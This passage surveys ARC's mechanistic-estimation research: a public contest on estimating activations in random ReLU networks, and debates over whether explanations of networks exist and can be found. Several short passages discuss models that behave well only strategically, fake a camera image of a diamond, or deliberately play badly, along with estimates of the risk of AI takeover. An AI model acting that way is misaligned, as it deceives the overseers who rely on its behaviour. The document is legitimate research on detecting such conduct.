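ARC has also looked for mechanistic estimates outside neural networks, in problems where the answer is the average of a product of many random factors. These problems have no trained weights, so an estimator needs no advice. Three examples are:

- **Halfspaces.** A random plane through the origin cuts space in half, and the task is to find how much of space lies on the chosen side of every one of many such planes. This equals the probability that every neuron in a single random ReLU layer is active. For two planes, the default of independence gives 1/4. If the directions perpendicular to them are 60 degrees apart, the true answer is 1/3.
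- **Satisfying assignments.** A random logic formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to count the ways of making every clause true. Each clause rules out one in eight combinations of its three variables. With 20 variables and 40 clauses, independence gives 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁴⁰ ≈ 5,000 solutions. The true count for a given formula differs because its clauses share variables.
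- **Permanents.** The task is to estimate the permanent of a random matrix, the quantity that caused difficulties for ARC's 2024 work on accuracy.

ARC's usual approach alternates between multiplying the next factor into the running product exactly and simplifying the result before it becomes too large to store. Cumulant propagation works the same way, carrying cumulants through a layer and then dropping the least important ones.

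The difficult part is deciding what to discard. ARC can't examine every later factor in advance, but it knows their distribution, so it can use standard linear algebra to calculate which features of the running product are most likely to affect the final average, and keep only those. This calculation is manageable when the problem has enough symmetry. ARC reports that the method roughly matches or beats sampling on halfspaces and satisfying assignments, apart from logarithmic factors, but remains further behind on permanents. It has shared these results as working notes, not yet as a paper.

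### A public contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on these algorithms. Contestants write a program that receives a random ReLU network's weights and estimates the mean activation of every neuron. AIcrowd ranks programs by their squared error on the last layer, measured against the means it found by running each network on a very large number of random inputs. Contestants can use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

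| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| FLOPs allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes | – | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In both prize phases, the budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. Under AIcrowd's *scoring model*, the score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, or by 0.1 if the program uses less than a tenth. Lower scores are better. A program that exceeds the budget on a network is scored as if it had answered zero.

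AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists first prizes of $25,000 and $50,000 for the two phases, and prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contributions. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, and indecipherable code written by language models. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see how much progress the models could make on a well-defined research problem.

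### Phase 1: better sampling wins at 32 layers

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Many of the strongest published entries choose their inputs before seeing the network. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) uses a fixed set of inputs whose directions are spread very evenly, so their errors partly cancel. This method scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times better than the reference for ordinary sampling.

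*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a forum survey by jamesrahenry (2026), describes several entries built on the same kind of design. These entries make limited use of the network, for example by skipping neurons that are almost never active. One contestant, kaileh57, proved that in an idealised model of infinitely wide networks, no fixed set of the same number of inputs with positive weights can improve on this approach by more than about 0.02%.

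Mechanistic entries did much worse. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two programs the team submitted, one based on ARC's algorithm and one designed only to score well. The first, a mechanistic program, estimates fourth cumulants from a few patterns in the covariances. This cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77% in the team's tests, but the error was still about eight times that of sampling with evenly spread inputs. The second program samples with evenly spread inputs, then corrects the result using cumulants from the early layers, which reduced its squared error by about 18%.

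| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | Cumulant propagation with fitted constants | 16.5 |
| Reference | Ordinary sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed, evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, best score | Evenly spread inputs with a correction from cumulants | 0.91 |
| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.18 |

The entry by ednacob came first on the final public leaderboard, after AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly low errors. Its squared error is about a fifth of what a fixed design of that size achieves. jamesrahenry infers that it must do more than use a fixed design with positive weights, possibly adapting to each network. Without a description of the method, nobody but ednacob can say whether it samples.

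Better estimates of means and covariances alone would not have matched ednacob's score. Another contestant, trim_qewas, looked for the best score that a method using only means and covariances could reach, by replacing the estimates at every layer with the true values. The result was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, about three times worse than ednacob's.

Whether an analytic method is more accurate than sampling depends largely on the network's shape. In a reply on the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with ordinary sampling, using the same number of FLOPs for each. The table gives the analytic method's squared error divided by sampling's, so a number below 1 means the analytic method had the lower error.

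| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The two methods are almost exactly equal on the Phase 1 networks, so improved sampling was enough to win. The comparison also supports the claim that cumulant methods depend on networks being wide relative to their depth.

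### Phase 2: cumulants win at 16 layers

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error of Kth-order propagation grows as (L/n)ᴷ, the third-order error should be about 500 times smaller.

*Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, gives the most detailed account of what followed. On 10 September, 504aldo was tenth of 139 and estimated that pure sampling would score about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The contestant's version of third-order cumulant propagation scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better.

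ARC's published third-order algorithm would have taken 3.7 times the permitted computation on these networks, so 504aldo had to compress it. Each ReLU layer adds new third cumulants, which every later layer then transforms. After a few layers, these contributions concentrate in fewer directions, and the program stores only those. Dropping the older contributions altogether took less computation but made the error many times larger.

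A second improvement halved the error. Fourth cumulants took too much computation to track in full, but 504aldo found that the part that mattered was nearly proportional to the covariances between neurons, with one constant for each layer. Nobody has explained why. The constants came from fitting eight other random networks, so this part of the estimate is not deduced purely from the weights. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

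The leader on 10 September was marius_binner, with a squared error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ using 16% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. None of the leading contestants had published their methods. Their scores are hundreds of times better than 504aldo's figure for sampling, so they very probably analyse the weights in some way. 504aldo's best guess was that they represent the cumulants quite differently, because they appeared to carry more information about fourth cumulants with less computation.

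Phase 2 entries are due by 17 October 2026. AIcrowd will decide the prizes by running each team's chosen program again on new random networks, not by the public scores. One contestant wrote in a forum post that the winners will be announced on 15 November.

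## 2025–2026: The dispute over whether explanations exist and can be found

ARC's programme can succeed only if every striking regularity in a computation has an explanation, and finding that explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Even if a network's behaviour has an explanation no larger than the network's weights, every method of searching for it might take impractically long. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes these two conditions as big bets. He thinks it very likely that explanations exist, but much less certain that anyone can find them.

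### Gowers's principle

The belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics. Mathematicians are often sure of unproved statements, such as that the digits of π are evenly distributed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers traced this confidence to what he calls the no-coincidence principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..."

Suppose that 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. A million random digits would include about 100,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 300, so 110,000 would be 33 standard deviations too many. Someone reasoning by induction would expect the excess to continue, while someone applying Gowers's principle would expect there to be a reason for it and would need to know that reason before predicting whether it continues.

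The reason need not be a proof. Below a given number, there tend to be slightly more primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave 1 (13 versus 11 below 100). Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but their proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

### A circuit that always misses

Gowers stated his principle informally, so nobody can prove or refute it. ARC formulated a precise version in 2023, and Neyman published it in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version concerns reversible circuits, which can be run backwards because every gate sends different inputs to different outputs.

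The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

1. For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
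2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 20. About 1.1 trillion of the 60-bit inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is

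(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000).

Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so chance alone should not produce even one with property P. But some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit and so turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones. ARC's intuition is that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains why, and that a short advice string can identify this structure.

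The second condition stops the verifier from accepting everything, but it also leaves room for mistakes. Some circuits copy their first n bits and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ combinations of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing n final zeros again. About 1/e of such circuits, or 37%, therefore have property P by chance, and the verifier must accept them. It may be unable to distinguish them from the other 63%, in which case it must accept the whole group. The conjecture allows this because random circuits almost never copy their first n bits.

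ARC arrived at this version after discarding simpler ones. One used the property that a circuit always outputs 1, but a verifier could check this on a few inputs without advice. Another concerned graphs with far too many triangles. ARC wrote in a reply on the forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that this version was true for a relatively uninteresting reason, because such graphs allow too little variety of structure.

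### Why a proof or a counterexample would be hard to find

If the 99% in the conjecture were replaced with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a circuit never outputs 1, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists, as well as ARC, think that NP = coNP is false.

The connection comes from a construction that starts with any circuit D with n input bits. A reversible circuit receives three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves all three unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P only if D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote states this condition backwards.) If a verifier never made mistakes, there would be a short proof for every such D that it never outputs 1.

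Allowing the verifier to be wrong about 1% of random circuits makes verification easier, because the verifier can then accept any circuit that looks non-random in a way that might produce property P, even if the circuit turns out not to have it. ARC still expects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property P purely by luck. But ARC thinks researchers could find a particular verifier that probably works.

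A counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits that all have property P, but for which the shortest advice that works grows faster than any polynomial. This would have to hold for every verifier. One reader pointed out that nobody could present such a family together with a proof that its members have property P, since a verifier could accept that proof as advice. Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive counterexamples. Someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

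There is little direct evidence about the conjecture. Neyman reports that ARC examined small reversible circuits drawn at random from those with property P, and that the structure that gave each circuit the property was obvious. Small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to spot, so this is weak evidence about large ones. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up on the forum, argues that with one further assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If so, refuting a strong version would show that at least one of the original conjecture and the assumption is false.

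ARC has written that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and change direction, if the conjecture were refuted. A proof would help it less, because the conjecture guarantees only that good advice exists, and the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

### From circuits to wide networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a version of the conjecture closer to machine learning. A coincidence is outrageous only compared with what we would expect from randomness, so they first asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. In a network that does, the output for one input should be almost useless for predicting the output for a different input.

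Whether this happens depends on the activation function φ. Let k be the correlation between the two inputs' values at some neuron, taken over random choices of the weights. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the correlation one layer later is

𝒞(k) = (φ̂₀² + φ̂₁²k + φ̂₂²k²/2 + …) / E[φ(z)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian and the φ̂ are the Hermite coefficients used in cumulant propagation. For ReLU, φ̂₀ is 0.399, the mean output of the single neuron. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.399²/0.5 ≈ 0.32 after one layer. This rises to 0.49 and then 0.60 over the next two, and it approaches 1 in deep networks.

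Subtracting 0.399 from every ReLU output removes the first term. A small correlation then shrinks by about a quarter at each layer, so 0.1 falls to roughly 0.005 after ten layers. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that correlations decay this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its output has a mean of zero for standard Gaussian inputs. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, also meets both conditions.

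Their proof uses an approximation from physics that ignores small effects of finite width. It also leaves more dependence between outputs than random reversible circuits have. Making the dependence exponentially small may take exponentially wide networks.

Dunbar and Aaronson then conjecture that a verifier exists for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per layer and a depth proportional to log n. The property it verifies is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The requirements on the verifier and the advice are the same as ARC's, including the 99%. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

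As printed, though, the property does not seem rare enough. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so we should expect one such output on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. The verifier would have to accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks, which is impossible. Restricting the property to the first half of the outputs would easily fix this, because the expected number of inputs that make that half all negative would be 2^(n/2), and the chance of there being none would be tiny. The problem does not undermine the underlying idea, but nobody has tested that idea on networks of any size.

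### Facts that are true for no reason

Several readers of Neyman's post thought the general principle was false. One cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that the only way to learn what many simple systems do is to run them. If an arbitrary cellular automaton stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation shorter than the run itself.

Hilton replied that such a fact isn't a coincidence in the relevant sense, because someone had to select it. If specifying a possibility takes 10 bits and each possibility has a 1% chance of occurring, then about 10 of the 1,024 possibilities will occur, and they need no explanation. A fact needs one only if its surprise, measured in bits, is much larger than the number of bits used to select it. Property P easily meets this condition. For n = 20, its surprise is about 1.5 million bits, while specifying one of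 the random circuits takes at most about 231,000.

The reader was unconvinced. Gödel showed that any formal system of proof leaves some true statements unproved, and the reader expected any system of heuristic arguments to have similar blind spots, each of which would look like a coincidence. Hilton's measure resolves the automaton example but not this objection. ARC's conjecture avoids part of the problem because it covers only one property of finite circuits and lets the verifier use any method. It is therefore easier to defend than Gowers's principle, but further from a claim about all neural networks.

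A conjecture in ordinary mathematics is also awkward for ARC. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size divisible by four. Matolcsi reports in his 2025 post on finding explanations, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for this and could not find one. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it is true for a simple reason nobody has noticed.

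### Whether logic and statistics combine

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC in 2024, had a different objection. ARC wanted one language for both logical proofs and statistical defaults such as the presumption of independence. He thought these were separate subjects that sometimes apply to the same example. DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that does not imply a grand theory combining the two fields.

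Divisibility gives a small example of this. If divisibility by 4 and by 6 were independent, 1/24 of whole numbers would be divisible by both, but the true figure is 1/12. As in the twin-prime count, considering evenness first corrects the estimate. Half of even numbers are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, and multiplying these fractions gives the correct proportion of even numbers divisible by both. Vaintrob noted that proving this independence among even numbers is ordinary mathematics, so the statistical language seemed to add nothing to the proof.

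In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), he largely withdrew the objection after a conversation with Aaronson. Trying to list every reason why a circuit might have a surprising property changed his mind. Suppose a circuit always outputs 0. One possible reason is that it outputs 1 only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and there are none. Another is that it outputs 1 only if a scrambled 100-bit number comes out as all zeros, which almost never happens by chance. A complete list needs both proofs and statistical estimates, and a single circuit might contain some components that need a proof and others that need an estimate.

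He still had two reservations. The first was that, by Gödel's theorem, no system can capture every reason. The second was that cryptography allows a circuit to have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can check, or even guess, without a secret key. The key itself could serve as advice, however, so cryptography is a stronger objection to the claim that explanations can be found than to the claim that they exist.

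Vaintrob also criticised ARC's plans for relying so much on one mathematical idea that had not yet produced results. He asked, for example, which independence assumption would suit the part of an image network that generates the texture of a cat's fur, and noted that ARC did not even have a guess. Hilton said this was probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began. He defended looking for a mathematical notion of explanation, but agreed that ARC had focused too much on one version of it.

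### Searching for explanations during training

In 2022, ARC gave its main argument that finding explanations takes little compute. Once a good explanation is formally defined, finding one becomes a search for the option with the best score, much like training a network. ARC then supposed that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, which for GPT-3 would mean at most 175 billion.

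Under this assumption, a blind search for the explanation would take no longer than a blind search for the model. But training improves a model through many small changes rather than by blind search, so the argument has to hold at each step. Given a good explanation of the current model, a small change to the weights should require only an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thought it very plausible that the argument would extend to gradient descent, but had no proof.

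ARC also knew that the assumption about size is false in general. The rules of the Game of Life fit in about 200 bits, but explaining some correlation between cells might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answered that a pattern can explain a strong correlation only if it appears often, so someone who uses as much computation searching random grids as the model uses simulating them should come across it. On this view, finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. ARC had neither a strong argument for this limit nor a clear counterexample.

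Christiano's 2026 version relies on the history of mathematics. People have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now discovers far more complicated phenomena, so he hopes it can also explain them, if someone can work out how to set up the search.

This history is stronger evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find. Mathematicians choose problems that seem likely to have elegant answers, and some explanations took generations to find. People also find explanations by inventing new concepts, whereas gradient descent improves a fixed set of parameters a little at a time. When one reader called the plan a bet on P = NP, Christiano replied that the two are unrelated. P = NP would mean that any solution that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly, but ARC only needs to explain models that an efficient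 training process has already found.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano puts the chance that explanations are this cheap to find at "less than 50-50". He gives a separate figure of about 10% for ARC achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. That outcome requires all of the following:

- ARC can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently.
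- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data.
- The resulting estimates are as accurate as ARC wants, including for questions that sampling cannot answer but that should be easy for someone who understood the model.

The 10% therefore allows for running out of time and for problems with data, as well as for explanations being too hard to find. It is a personal judgement, not a calculation. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while he gave them about 0%.

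Christiano considers a 10% chance worth pursuing because he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Including smaller ways the work might help, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

### Barack Obama and gravity

Matolcsi worries mainly about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of American politics, and no analysis of the weights will find that reason. An explanation therefore has to take some facts of this kind, which he calls empirical regularities, as given. But if it may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it is useless for detecting a model that behaves well only as a strategy.

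In 2025, ARC had no clear rule for where the search for explanations should stop. Matolcsi describes its plan as giving the search a fixed amount of computation and a loss that rewards explaining what matters most. He calls the problem of using this computation well "capacity allocation". Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A loss that rewards deeper explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. The search could use up its computation on such discoveries before it reached the part of the model that matters for safety.

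ARC usually answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise. A model that writes code relies on a Python interpreter, and one that searches the web relies on what people have written there. Explaining why such a model succeeds seems to require facts about the interpreter or the web pages that its weights do not contain.

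He raised a related problem about goals. We can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent employees want to keep them stocked, even if we don't know where they buy the food. An explanation of an AI system that hires people or builds other AI systems would probably need to appeal to goals in a similar way. But "a competent system wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the system protects the diamond or fakes the picture.

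ARC's plan to search for explanations by following a model through training also has a practical difficulty. Language models first learn to predict text and only later learn particular tasks, so the search would have to start by explaining text prediction in general. If a developer keeps training an old model further instead of starting a new one, ARC will have missed the stage when most of the structure formed.

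One reply to Matolcsi compared the search for explanations to training. Developers don't specify which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from others, because reducing the loss determines this automatically. The reply suggested that a suitable loss might do the same for explanations. Matolcsi objected that training only has to find something that performs well. An explanation must also reveal scheming that doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on thousands of other irrelevant details, and Matolcsi considered this the hardest part.

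ARC has since changed its position. In a later reply under the same post, it says its plan has become much more concrete over the past year and no longer appears to need anything like capacity allocation. It adds that Matolcsi wrote before the matching sampling principle had reshaped its research. That principle may explain the change. An estimator that only has to match sampling's accuracy on an average can treat falling apples and the orbiting Moon as separate facts, unless connecting them would improve the estimate. This addresses the diversion into physics better than it addresses scheming, because an accurate average over ordinary inputs can still miss a strategy that affects only rare ones.

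### Inputs known only from examples

Matolcsi objected to low probability estimation because there is no exact distribution for real inputs. The same problem affects the search for explanations. An ARC researcher who replied to him came to agree that no realistic application can avoid it, since any model that poses a serious alignment problem will have learned from real data. The researcher expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but thought both were worth studying in parallel.

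Christiano relies on ARC's rule that an estimator may learn about the world from examples, but not about the model. The estimator learns a set of hypotheses that describe the data, then uses a mechanistic argument to derive how the model behaves if those hypotheses are true. Suppose one hypothesis is that "Obama" follows "Barack" 95% of the time. If the estimator can show from the weights that the model always predicts "Obama" after "Barack", it can conclude that the model is right there 95% of the time, without explaining why the two words occur together so often.

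The conclusion is then only as reliable as the hypotheses, which would themselves come from machine learning. Christiano accepts that the hypotheses must generalise well to new situations. If they assign almost no probability to the situation in which a model misbehaves, even a perfect analysis of the model will still be reassuring.

Christiano divides the remaining work into stages. ARC is studying computations in which every quantity has a precise definition. The next stage would cover things that people can observe but not define mathematically, such as what a camera records. The hardest stage concerns hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. One might define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations, but he describes his ideas about this as far from a complete story.

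A reader suggested chess programs as an intermediate step. Christiano agreed that they avoid some of the difficulty with unknown inputs, because the rules of chess are exact, but he expected the explanation to be just as hard to find as for a language model. A good explanation would predict how often a program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games. If the program chose to play badly in certain positions, the explanation would predict a lower chance of winning there without mentioning a choice.

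### Which objections the 2026 results touch

The random-network estimates of Wu and colleagues partly answer Vaintrob's complaint about the lack of results. Wu and colleagues studied particular systems under specific assumptions, as he had advised ARC to do. They also combined exact steps with statistical defaults in one calculation, which he had once doubted could be done in any interesting way. But random weights contain no learned structure, so there was no striking regularity to explain and no explanation to search for. The results therefore provide little evidence for or against either of Christiano's bets.

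The 432-weight network is a better test of how hard explanations are to find. Gradient descent found the network, yet people who have worked on it at length still cannot derive its accuracy. Matolcsi's worry about empirical regularities cannot account for this failure, because the task and the inputs are exactly defined. The failure does not refute the bet, since ARC wants an algorithm to search for explanations and has not yet built one. Christiano admits that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks as thoroughly as it wants, and says that explaining the AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone.

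A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but has kept the code private. The result, 0.953019, supposedly matches random sampling to all six decimal places. Random sampling would normally need roughly 200 billion inputs to agree that closely with an independent calculation, so both numbers may well come from the same set of inputs. If so, the calculation would not be a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense.

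Matolcsi had said in advance that a single method that explained several networks performing different algorithmic tasks would surprise him greatly and give him hope for realistic models. Explanations for one task would impress him less, and he would want to see the details. ARC's most complete explanations cover networks with 10 and 32 weights from the same family, and each required its own analysis by hand. None of the 2026 results involves outside tools, other agents or real-world data, so they don't address his objections on those points.

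Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training does. He also thinks there is a significant probability that, if the overall bet is wrong, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his return, or by about the middle of 2027.
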